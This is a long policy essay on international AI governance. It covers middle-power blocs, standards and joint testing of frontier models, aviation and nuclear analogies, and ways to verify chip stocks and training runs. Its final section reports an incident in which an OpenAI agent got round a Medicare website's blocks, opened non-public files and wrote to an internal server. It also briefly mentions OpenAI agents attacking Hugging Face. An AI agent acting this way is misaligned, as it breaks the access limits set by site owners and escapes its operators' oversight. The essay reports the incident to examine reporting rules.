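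Control over cloud services also depends on who owns them. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are American, so the US government can restrict access to it more easily than any other government can. A host country such as Malaysia can close a data centre on its territory, but the customer may be able to rent elsewhere. The United States therefore holds most of the strongest substitutes for federal enforcement, and it is also the country that a joint body would find hardest to overrule.

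### Would a bloc of middle powers bind the leading developers?

Most AI customers, however, live outside the United States and China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Middle powers are countries with some international influence but no superpower status, and the candidates include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

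An example with invented figures shows how far this leverage might go. Suppose an American developer earns $5 billion a year in profit in the bloc. Each year it releases one new model, which adds $2 billion a month to its worldwide profit, with a fifth of that increase coming from the bloc.

| The bloc's demand | Cost to the developer | Cheaper to comply than to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and an audit | $0.1 billion | Yes |
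| The same, plus three months' delay in the bloc | $1.3 billion | Yes |
| The same, plus three months' delay worldwide | $6.1 billion | No |

The bloc can get the developer to accept its tests and audit, and to delay the model's release within the bloc. But it can't delay the release worldwide, because the developer would lose more money by waiting than by giving up the bloc's market. A hacker in a country outside the bloc could therefore still use the model to attack a hospital inside it. Adding members would enlarge the market and let the bloc demand more, but each new member would have to pass and enforce the necessary law.

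The EU has already tried the less burdensome demands on a smaller scale. It sets conditions for selling models in its market, and OpenAI and Anthropic have sent the Commission incident reports. This suggests that LaForge and Orr's proposal could hold American developers to its demands on testing, audits and information, provided the US government lets them comply.

Washington might not yield to a bloc's threat to bar a model. Leicht credits the US government with some success in frustrating the AI Act through threats and bargaining. *The Moonshot*, which Leicht wrote after the June suspension, goes further and argues that no economic interdependence truly binds the present administration. Barring a model would also deprive the bloc's own hospitals and companies of it. If they depend on the model, the threat is less believable, and members would be tempted to make exceptions.

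Chinese developers are harder to reach this way if they publish their weights. The bloc could ban sales of an unaudited model and stop local cloud companies from hosting it, which would matter to a developer that wants business customers. But it could not stop individuals from downloading the weights. A developer that earns most of its money in China would also have less to lose from these restrictions.

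Opinions differ on how much middle powers can achieve by cooperating. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that these countries are stronger together. Foreign Policy's *Middle Powers Can't Shape the Global Order* (2026) accepts that cooperation can make them less dependent on the great powers but doubts that it gives them much influence over those powers. At a meeting in Ottawa, reported in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one adviser said nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause today, and so argued for building a coalition first. Another participant said that staff at several American developers want middle powers to step in, though this report is second-hand and anonymous.

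### Leicht's case against building institutions now

Leicht's main objection is that the United States needs little from other countries on AI. Most frontier developers are American, so Americans could mostly use state or federal law to change how companies build or release models. The United States may want military bases or help with export controls from its allies, but it doesn't want them to regulate AI more. China could not lead in its place, because countries that followed a Chinese plan would risk losing American chips and models. He argues that middle powers lack both the leverage and the expertise to push the United States and China into an agreement.

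He therefore expects governments to act only after something has gone wrong, through narrow deals that leaders make in a hurry. He recommends preparing short, separable proposals that leaders could use in a crisis. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) sees a better opportunity for middle powers in adopting frontier AI well in their governments and economies.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that Washington needs little from other governments. American law can govern American developers, but it cannot make a Chinese laboratory test a model or keep the model's weights private, and a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans. An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including itself, to build an AI that could overpower governments. Countries could use export controls and sanctions to deter anyone who tried.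 The essay gives a reason for an agreement but does not show that one is likely, since it admits that Washington has very little interest in cooperating.

American leaders might accept an arrangement they control. BetaKit cites a report that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition at the G7 summit in June 2026, and that Canada's prime minister agreed the United States could lead one. That would weaken Leicht's claim but not refute it, because a coalition on American terms may require very little of American companies.

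A formal treaty faces a further obstacle because two-thirds of the US Senate must approve it. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Congress. Even if they all voted for a treaty, it would need 11 more votes and a president willing to negotiate it. AI security advisers Jeremie and Edouard Harris call a treaty a non-starter for this reason in their interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. They expect the American and Chinese presidents to strike an emergency deal after an AI accident that kills a great many people.

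### Ball's case for private bodies

Ball objects on principle because he holds that each country has the right to decide how it uses AI, within very wide limits set only by truly catastrophic harms. He also doesn't see how anyone could enforce even those limits without watching every use of AI in the world. He argues that the United States should concentrate on oversight at home and design it so that other countries can adopt it.

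Under Ball's own scheme, a government commission licenses several competing private bodies, which set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers join voluntarily and in return get protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The commission can withdraw a private body's licence if it ignores violations. He expects such bodies to work across borders more readily than governments do.

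An auditor can open offices in several countries, but the protection from lawsuits comes from national law, and a licence from an American commission would not bind a court in Brazil. Each government would have to offer its own protection for the incentive to work in its country, and a developer that saw little risk of being sued could stay out of the scheme. Governments would still need to cooperate, though on the narrower question of whose auditors to recognise.

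Foreign governments may also ask who controls the private body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body anchored in the United States. The Geneva Graduate Institute objects that countries unlikely ever to host a leading laboratory are in effect being asked to choose someone else's approach. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that these countries may suffer a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud and cyberattacks. Ball's sovereignty argument protects a country's choices about its own use of AI, but gives it no say over a model that someone else releases and a criminal then uses against it.

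### Preparing before a crisis

Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that governments should start building an international AI agency now. Leicht would wait for the political opening, but he also gives the best reason to prepare for it. He compares crisis deals to the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators pushed experts aside and made mistakes that destabilised Europe.

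In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position from an American point of view. They want to extend the US lead over China, partly for leverage in negotiations, while developing verification technology and keeping diplomatic options open. The Harrises agree that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist yet.

Much of this work can begin without a treaty. Several governments could train inspectors together, agree on how to interpret test results and find out which data their companies will share. If leaders then had only a few days to negotiate, they could assign the work to people who already knew how to do it.

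## Who should set the standards and run the tests?

Testing a frontier model involves four tasks, and governments could share any one of them without the others, so a promise to test models together may mean they have agreed on very little. Suppose several governments fear that a new model could break into hospital computers. First, they need a way to measure its hacking ability, such as a set of practice networks for it to attack. Second, somebody has to run the test. Third, the governments need a pass mark, for example that the model may break into no more than one network in ten. Fourth, if the model fails, somebody has to decide whether to delay it, demand better safeguards or allow its release anyway.

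### Which of the four tasks gain from being joint?

Agreeing on how to test models is the easiest task to share and probably the most useful. Two institutes can test the same model in good faith and still report very different results. Suppose a model breaks into any given network on 10% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt per network will report a success rate of about 10%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If governments agree on a pass mark but not on a method, the same model can therefore pass in one country and fail in another.

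Governments give up little by agreeing on a common testing method, since each can still draw its own conclusions from the results. But the choice of method isn't entirely neutral, because a government that wants its own companies to do well can argue for fewer attack attempts per test, even though a real attacker may be willing to keep trying for a week.

Joint testing would help governments that lack experts, but a single international laboratory would sometimes be wrong, and every member would then rely on the same wrong result. If one institute misses a dangerous ability one time in five, two institutes whose mistakes are unrelated will both miss it only one time in 25. That gain disappears if both use the same flawed test, and two institutes also raise more false alarms than one. Some tests also depend on classified knowledge of weapons, which governments will not give to an international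 staff. A sensible compromise is for a few national institutes to run a common core of tests, add some of their own, and share the results with governments that have no institute.

Setting the pass mark jointly is harder because governments differ in how much risk they accept. The earlier two-country example suggests a common minimum rather than a uniform mark. The difficulty of agreeing depends largely on what happens to a model that fails. Governments could probably agree on a hacking score that triggers further tests long before they agreed on one that keeps a model off the market.

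A government is least willing to be outvoted on what to do about the test results. The first three tasks can go ahead without that decision.

### How civil aviation divides the work

Civil aviation has split similar tasks between states and a joint body since the 1940s. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for aircraft, airlines, pilots and airports. Two-thirds of a council elected by the members can adopt a standard, which takes effect unless a majority of all members object. States have therefore pooled the power to set standards, but a state that cannot comply with one may keep its own rules if it tells ICAO how they differ.

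Each state, not ICAO, certifies its own airlines. It also approves the aircraft its manufacturers design. Under the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, other members must recognise certificates issued under rules at least as strict as the ICAO minimum.

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited the states. Its auditors check whether a country has the necessary laws, enough qualified inspectors, and a record of making airlines fix problems. They publish a score for how far the country has put the standards into effect, and they can declare a "significant safety concern" if it is letting airlines fly without meeting the minimum requirements.

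Thailand failed in this way in 2015, when the auditors found that its regulator had not checked airlines properly before certifying them. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and ICAO put a public red flag against the country that June. In December the United States downgraded Thailand's rating, which prevented its airlines from opening new American routes. The European Union looked at the same problem and banned no Thai airlines. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. The United States did not restore Thailand's full rating until 2025.

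ICAO set the standard and ran the audit, while each government decided how to respond to the result. Three governments and the EU made different decisions, and nobody disputed ICAO's authority.

Recognising other countries' certificates can also spread one regulator's mistake around the world. Most countries accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European regulators later insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. This is a good reason to have at least two institutes test the most dangerous AI abilities, even when one result would satisfy the rules.

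Aviation regulators also have advantages that AI institutes lack. They can learn from decades of accident investigations, and a new aircraft takes years to develop. A government can also refuse to let a plane land on its territory, but a model can reach users there over the internet.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adapts this system to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws), not developers or models. A jurisdiction would qualify if its oversight of civilian AI met international standards, and its own regulator would continue to license and supervise companies.

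Members would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that did not impose them would risk losing its own certificate.

One attraction is that auditors would mostly examine a government's laws, staff and files, so they would not need a copy of a developer's weights. The drawback is that they would learn about the models only through the regulator they were checking. A regulator that kept neat files but ran poor tests might pass. Spot checks inside a company would catch more, but they require inspection rights that governments find much harder to grant.

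Suppose a country fails its audit. It has one frontier developer and a good AI law, but its regulator employs four engineers and has accepted the developer's own test results without checking them. The organisation gives the country a year to hire staff and repeat the tests. The country misses the deadline and loses its certificate. Members then stop buying its AI products and stop selling it chips. The country's careful companies lose their markets along with the careless one. This is unfair to them, but it gives them a strong reason to press their government for a better regulator.

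Invented figures show when this pressure would work. The country earns $4 billion a year in profit from exporting AI products. Proper oversight would cost it $2 billion a year, mostly because its developer would have to delay new models.

| Share of exports going to members | Annual loss if uncertified | Cheaper to fix the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1 billion | No |
| 50% | $2 billion | No difference |
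| 75% | $3 billion | Yes |

The scheme needs members that buy a large share of the world's AI before it can discipline anyone. Cutting off chips would add pressure, but only if the countries that make the chips and their components had joined. With few members, the threat would mainly affect countries that already depend on those members.

If the United States failed, the members would have to stop buying American models and the many products built on them, even though the United States would still supply most of the world's AI computing power. They might well find a reason to pass it. The scheme looks much better suited to keeping other countries from becoming havens for careless developers, after the United States has accepted the standards, than to making the United States accept them.

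The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether engineers designed a car part with an uncertified model. If AI becomes a routine tool in most industries, a ban on everything made with it would cover most trade. Governments would also have to defend the ban under World Trade Organization rules, which restrict discrimination between members but allow exceptions for purposes such as health and security. A narrower ban on AI services and advanced chips would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on the uncertified country.

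### What have the national institutes done together?

Governments already have a body for developing common tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 with the United States as its first chair. According to the UK government's announcement *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The announcement listed ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

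From the start, the members wanted common ways to interpret tests as well as run them, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. They had completed three joint exercises by July 2025.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | How |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open-weight model from Meta | The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages |
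| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages | Over 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards |
| July 2025 | Open and closed models working as agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools | Public tests of information leaks, fraud and hacking |

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that hold in English also hold in languages such as Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards' strength varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes had another AI model grade the answers and people check them, and the two did not always agree. Two reported scores can therefore differ partly because of the grader, so a common method also has to specify who or what does the grading. The institutes recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions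 for human graders.

The institutes used the third exercise mainly to study how to test agents, not to rank the models. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the United Kingdom led that on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains that the country drew on outside researchers as well as government scientists. A government can therefore contribute without employing all the necessary experts itself.

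The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third exercise, not including the United States. (Japan's AI Safety Institute counts ten countries in its notice about the second and third exercises.) The US absence is a serious gap because CAISI has better access to unreleased American models than most of its partners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that in May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

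These exercises give little evidence on whether two institutes working separately would reach the same verdict about a dangerous model. In the language tests, institutes contributed the languages they knew rather than each repeating the whole exercise. The pre-release testing of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 is a better example, because the American and British institutes both tested the model's hacking ability. But they used different sets of tasks, so nobody could tell how much of the gap between their scores came from the tasks. A useful next exercise would have several institutes test one unreleased model independently on the same tasks and publish where they disagreed.

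The network's results are modest, but they suggest that measurement is a good place to start. Its ten very different members, including the United States and the EU, have worked on methods together without giving up any decision-making power. The network cannot set a pass mark and its findings bind nobody, so in Hooghe and Marks's terms, its members have pooled no authority and delegated almost none.

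### Sensitive results and rival standards

Joint work on a dangerous, unreleased model would require more trust than the exercises did, and some governments are building that trust in pairs. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada renewed their 2024 AI security partnership. They promise standards that would let each country recognise the other's security practices, and they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). They also plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand as well. Kenya and Singapore belong to the testing network but not to the Five Eyes, so they might get only the conclusions.

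It is less clear which American results the others would receive. President Trump's June executive order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of pre-release access and gives NIST only a consultative role. In August, Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this arrangement would connect to CAISI's testing or run separately. A foreign institute could hardly agree to rely on American results without knowing which agency would produce them.

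China is building its own institutions. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their tests for AI models. Tanner and colleagues also report that 29 countries signed an agreement that month to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. If the Chinese project and the existing network develop different methods, each side could dismiss the other's results. Two sets of tests would still help if both sides published them, because two sets, like two institutes, would catch more problems than one.

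The UN includes both camps. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose a common framework for frontier testing, with shared risk categories, minimum disclosure rules and templates for recognising other countries' work. They hope the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance will produce all this, but it is an informal forum that does not negotiate treaties, and it received no new money from the regular budget. That makes it a poor place to run tests, though it may be able to settle on definitions.

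### What would the proposals of 2026 pool?

In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Including China would be an advantage over the existing network. However, the body could develop benchmarks and coordinate policy without having the power to take binding votes.

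Sam Altman followed in July with a newspaper article that called for a "simple framework". He proposed an American-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Chesterman and Hall replied that this would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but objected that Altman had left out the UN. They argued that companies should be heard but should not set the terms.

Their alternative is an international AI agency that would support common testing standards and help governments build expertise, but would not license every model. They would let willing countries begin without the United States and China, although they accept that both will be indispensable in the long run. The choice between their plan and OpenAI's depends partly on which plan's weakness would do more harm at the start. An agency without the United States would struggle to test unreleased American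 models, while a forum run by the United States might test them thoroughly but then set a pass mark that suits American companies. American leadership seems acceptable for agreeing on test methods, because it brings access to the models. Other countries would find it much harder to accept if the same forum also set pass marks.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It asks governments to coordinate common standards and make sure that every region has access to trusted testing. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

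The Norwegian prime minister compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The atomic agency checks nuclear material itself, whereas ICAO mostly checks governments. The statement is compatible with either model. The Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the statement does not create an agency or specify the thresholds.

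The Paris call for AI safety and security, signed on 9 November, focuses more on practical work than on new institutions. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, based on the existing network's work. The framework covers malicious use, including hacking and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Results that aren't sensitive will go into a public repository in a standard format, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers also promise to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate models.

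| Proposal | How to measure | Who runs the tests | Pass mark | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's body (May) | Joint benchmarks | Not settled | Not settled | Governments coordinate on high-risk uses |
| Chesterman and Hall's agency (July) | Joint standards | Governments, with the agency's help | Not settled | No licence for every model |
| Call for Control (September) | Common standards | Developers and independent evaluators | Capability thresholds, still undefined | States meet |
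| Paris call (November) | Common framework and format | Independent experts, with developers' help | Not settled | Each signatory decides |

All four proposals favour joint measurement, and none clearly gives a joint body the final decision on a model. That may be because vague proposals attract support more easily, but it is also consistent with measurement being easier to share than final decisions. The Call for Control goes furthest towards a shared pass mark. Its thresholds would lead governments to meet without committing them to an outcome, which is about as much as a divided group of states could accept at first.

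The public repository may be the most useful of these promises. Governments without an institute could read the results for free, and researchers could see when two institutes had measured the same ability differently. The repository's weakness is its exception for sensitive information. The most dangerous findings are the most likely to qualify, and developers may want the exception to cover embarrassing ones too. Requiring the repository to list every test, even if the result stays secret, would make failures harder to hide.

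### Who did not sign?

The Call for Control had 22 signatories at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among them. Only five of the testing network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). But the US government has stayed in the network and let CAISI test models, so it may object more to international control than to shared measurement.

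France organised the Paris call and signed it with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. China did not sign it. The leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting, as did the American treasury secretary, but their countries are not on the Canadian government's list of signatories, which appears in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). However, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first endorsers.

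Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. BetaKit notes that Google and Meta did not. The call is voluntary, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such promises will not work without regulators to follow up on them. Google's absence illustrates his point, since a law would have covered it anyway.

For testing, though, having the companies sign may matter more than having the missing governments sign. OpenAI and Anthropic can let a foreign institute examine a model before release without a treaty, as Anthropic did with the British institute in 2024. The US government could still stop them, and after its order on Fable 5 the companies would probably ask its permission first.

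## Who should inspect, and which incidents should be reported abroad?

A test covers only the model that a developer hands over. An inspector can check whether the developer has trained another one, whether its safety records are genuine and whether its chips are where it says they are. No international body has the authority to do this for AI, but nuclear inspectors have done something similar for more than sixty years.

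### Three ways to share nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors read the plants' accounts, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. They then check a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

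A small remainder is normal because no plant can measure its material exactly. The agency worries when the remainder approaches a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

If the figures don't match, the agency asks the state for an explanation. If the state doesn't give a good one, the 35 governments on the agency's Board of Governors can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. In 1992, samples that inspectors took in North Korea contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two more sites, and the Board reported it to the Council. Nobody could make North Korea resolve the discrepancy, and it later announced that it was leaving the treaty.

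The IAEA's inspections in Iraq had a different weakness, because they mostly covered what Iraq had declared. This let Iraq run a secret weapons programme before 1991, partly in buildings close to ones the agency was inspecting. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, inspects companies. Plant operators send their accounts straight to the European Commission, whose inspectors can demand access to places, records and people. The Commission can penalise operators directly, and its strongest sanction is to take away their nuclear material. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration. The IAEA also inspects in the EU. The two bodies share equipment and often visit together, but each draws its own conclusions.

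Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Both had enriched uranium in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After they returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, to run the inspections. Discrepancies go to a commission with two members from each country, so neither side can outvote the other. The IAEA also inspects both countries, which reassures outsiders that the neighbours are not covering for each other.

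| | IAEA | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it inspects | States | Companies and other operators in the EU | Plants in each country, using the other's inspectors |
| What inspectors may see | Declared material and sites; more under the 1997 protocol | Places, records and people connected with civil material | Declared material and sites |
| Who follows up a discrepancy | Board of Governors, then the Security Council | Commission, which can penalise the operator | Joint commission, then the two governments |
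| What members may keep secret | Sensitive designs, which inspectors may have to read on site | Material for defence | Commercial and technical secrets |

IAEA members have kept secrets without making inspection useless. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant from IAEA inspectors behind panels, saying it wanted to protect its technology. After months of argument, the two sides agreed that inspectors could check the surrounding pipes and valves without a full view of the machines. This let them measure what went in and came out, which was what they needed to know. An AI developer might accept similarly limited inspections more readily than a general right to look around.

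The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept international inspections, although all five have opened some civil plants voluntarily. An AI agreement that exempted the leading countries would fail because it would leave out nearly all frontier developers.

### What could an AI inspector check?

Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since they are physical objects that inspectors can count. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, tracking its owners and auditing a random sample. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control each have between six and 59 manufacturers.

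By a rough calculation, inspectors could tolerate a few dozen missing chips, but not tens of thousands. A realistic speed for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, is 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, training a model at the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, which is a little over three months with 30,000 chips or about eight years with 1,000.

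An inspector can detect a large diversion of registered chips by checking a small random sample. If a country secretly moved 30,000 of its million registered chips, 3% would be missing. An inspector who tried to find 100 registered chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But this method would miss smuggled chips that were never registered, much as the IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme.

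Electricity use could help inspectors find hidden clusters of chips. A cluster of 30,000 chips would draw around 40 megawatts with its cooling, and utility records or satellite images might reveal it. However, inspectors couldn't reliably tell from a busy data centre's power bill whether it was training a model or just answering customers' questions.

Belfield would therefore have the largest data centres send auditors anonymous reports on how their chips are used. He cites a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit for checking the reports. An auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is working on.

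Inspectors could also check a developer's training records. During training, the developer would deposit digital fingerprints of its data, its code and successive versions of the model. A fingerprint does not reveal a file's contents, but changing the file changes the fingerprint. Inspectors could later pick a stretch of training between two saved versions, repeat it on the developer's computers and see whether it turns the first version into the second. A match would be good evidence that the records are genuine. It would not rule out a second model trained elsewhere, so inspectors would need to count chips as well.

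The same fingerprints would make on-site testing more useful, because inspectors could confirm, without the weights ever leaving the building, that customers were using the model the institutes had tested.

### How much of this works today?

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues find that even if states are able and willing to cheat, governments could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances, and some with existing hardware and few inspections. Broader agreements would need monitoring equipment in data centres around the world. This equipment could make inspection more acceptable because it would be more precise and less intrusive than human inspectors.

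In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the devices have not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent.

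The table sorts the four kinds of check by what they would require.

| Check | Possible with existing equipment | Needs new equipment or more research |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | A register and random visits | Chips that prove their location and resist tampering |
| Electricity | Meters, bills and satellite images | Monitors that distinguish training from other work |
| Training records | Reading files, interviewing staff, repeating short stretches with the developer's help | Devices that both sides trust to record the work without revealing secrets |
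| Tests on site | Supervised access to a model | Proof that the same model is running everywhere else |

Proof of location is probably closest to ready. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second is at most 300 km away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location partly from such delays. But because the software is optional, owners can avoid the check by not installing it.

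Governments could start checking modest promises now, such as a promise to declare every large data centre. They would need better equipment before they relied on inspection to verify an agreement to halt training.

### Why is software harder to account for than uranium?

The IAEA's accounting can reveal a theft of uranium because taking 25 kg leaves the stock 25 kg short. An inspector who checked a model's weights the same way would find nothing missing, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

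The significant quantity also falls over time. A bomb of a given design will always need a similar amount of uranium, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the requirement halves every year, the dangerous number of chips falls from 30,000 to 7,500 in two years. The inspector who checks 100 chips out of a million then has only a 53% chance of finding a gap that size.

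Belfield concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. When he wrote in September 2024, American developers had to tell their government about very large training runs and data centres. President Trump revoked the order that required this in January 2025, so an inspector in the United States would now start with less information.

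Inspectors can more easily confirm that nobody is secretly training a very large model than that nobody has a copy of an existing one, because training requires large buildings full of scarce chips, while a copy fits on one drive.

For the United States and China, the most realistic nuclear precedent is ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency, because two rivals can inspect each other without first agreeing to obey a global agency. They would still need a reason to begin. Argentina and Brazil built trust through years of visits before signing anything, and neither had a commercial lead worth trillions of dollars to protect. The EU could follow Euratom more easily, since the AI Office already deals directly with developers. Elsewhere, each government could keep the power to inspect its own developers and let inspectors from partner countries join. Belfield suggests trial inspections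 of data centres, and two allies could run one without a treaty.

### An AI agent in a Medicare website

Inspectors may not be there when something goes wrong, so governments also depend on developers to report incidents. Those reports can take a long time to arrive, as Australia learned in 2026.

On 18 June, in an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent was looking up public spending on medicines on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way round. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government has not explained how the agent got in.

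The damage was small. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The agent may also have visited three other government sites, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said its behaviour there appeared "entirely normal".

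OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, during a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later complained to Sam Altman that the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Marles had met Altman about a week before the email arrived, Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports.

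The email came 84 days after the intrusion. For the first 54 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for the other 30 it knew but had not told Australia. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the second period.

| Rule | Latest date for telling Australia | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 84 |
| 15 days from discovery | 26 August | 69 |
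| 72 hours from discovery | 14 August | 57 |
| 24 hours from discovery | 12 August | 55 |
| Weekly review of agents' activity, then 72 hours | 28 June | 10 |

A 72-hour reporting deadline would have saved 27 days, and a 24-hour deadline only two more. Adding a weekly review to the 72-hour deadline could have saved another 47 days if the review had caught the intrusion, and OpenAI would then have had warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The most valuable rule would therefore have required the company to check what its agents were doing, which a reporting deadline alone does not do.

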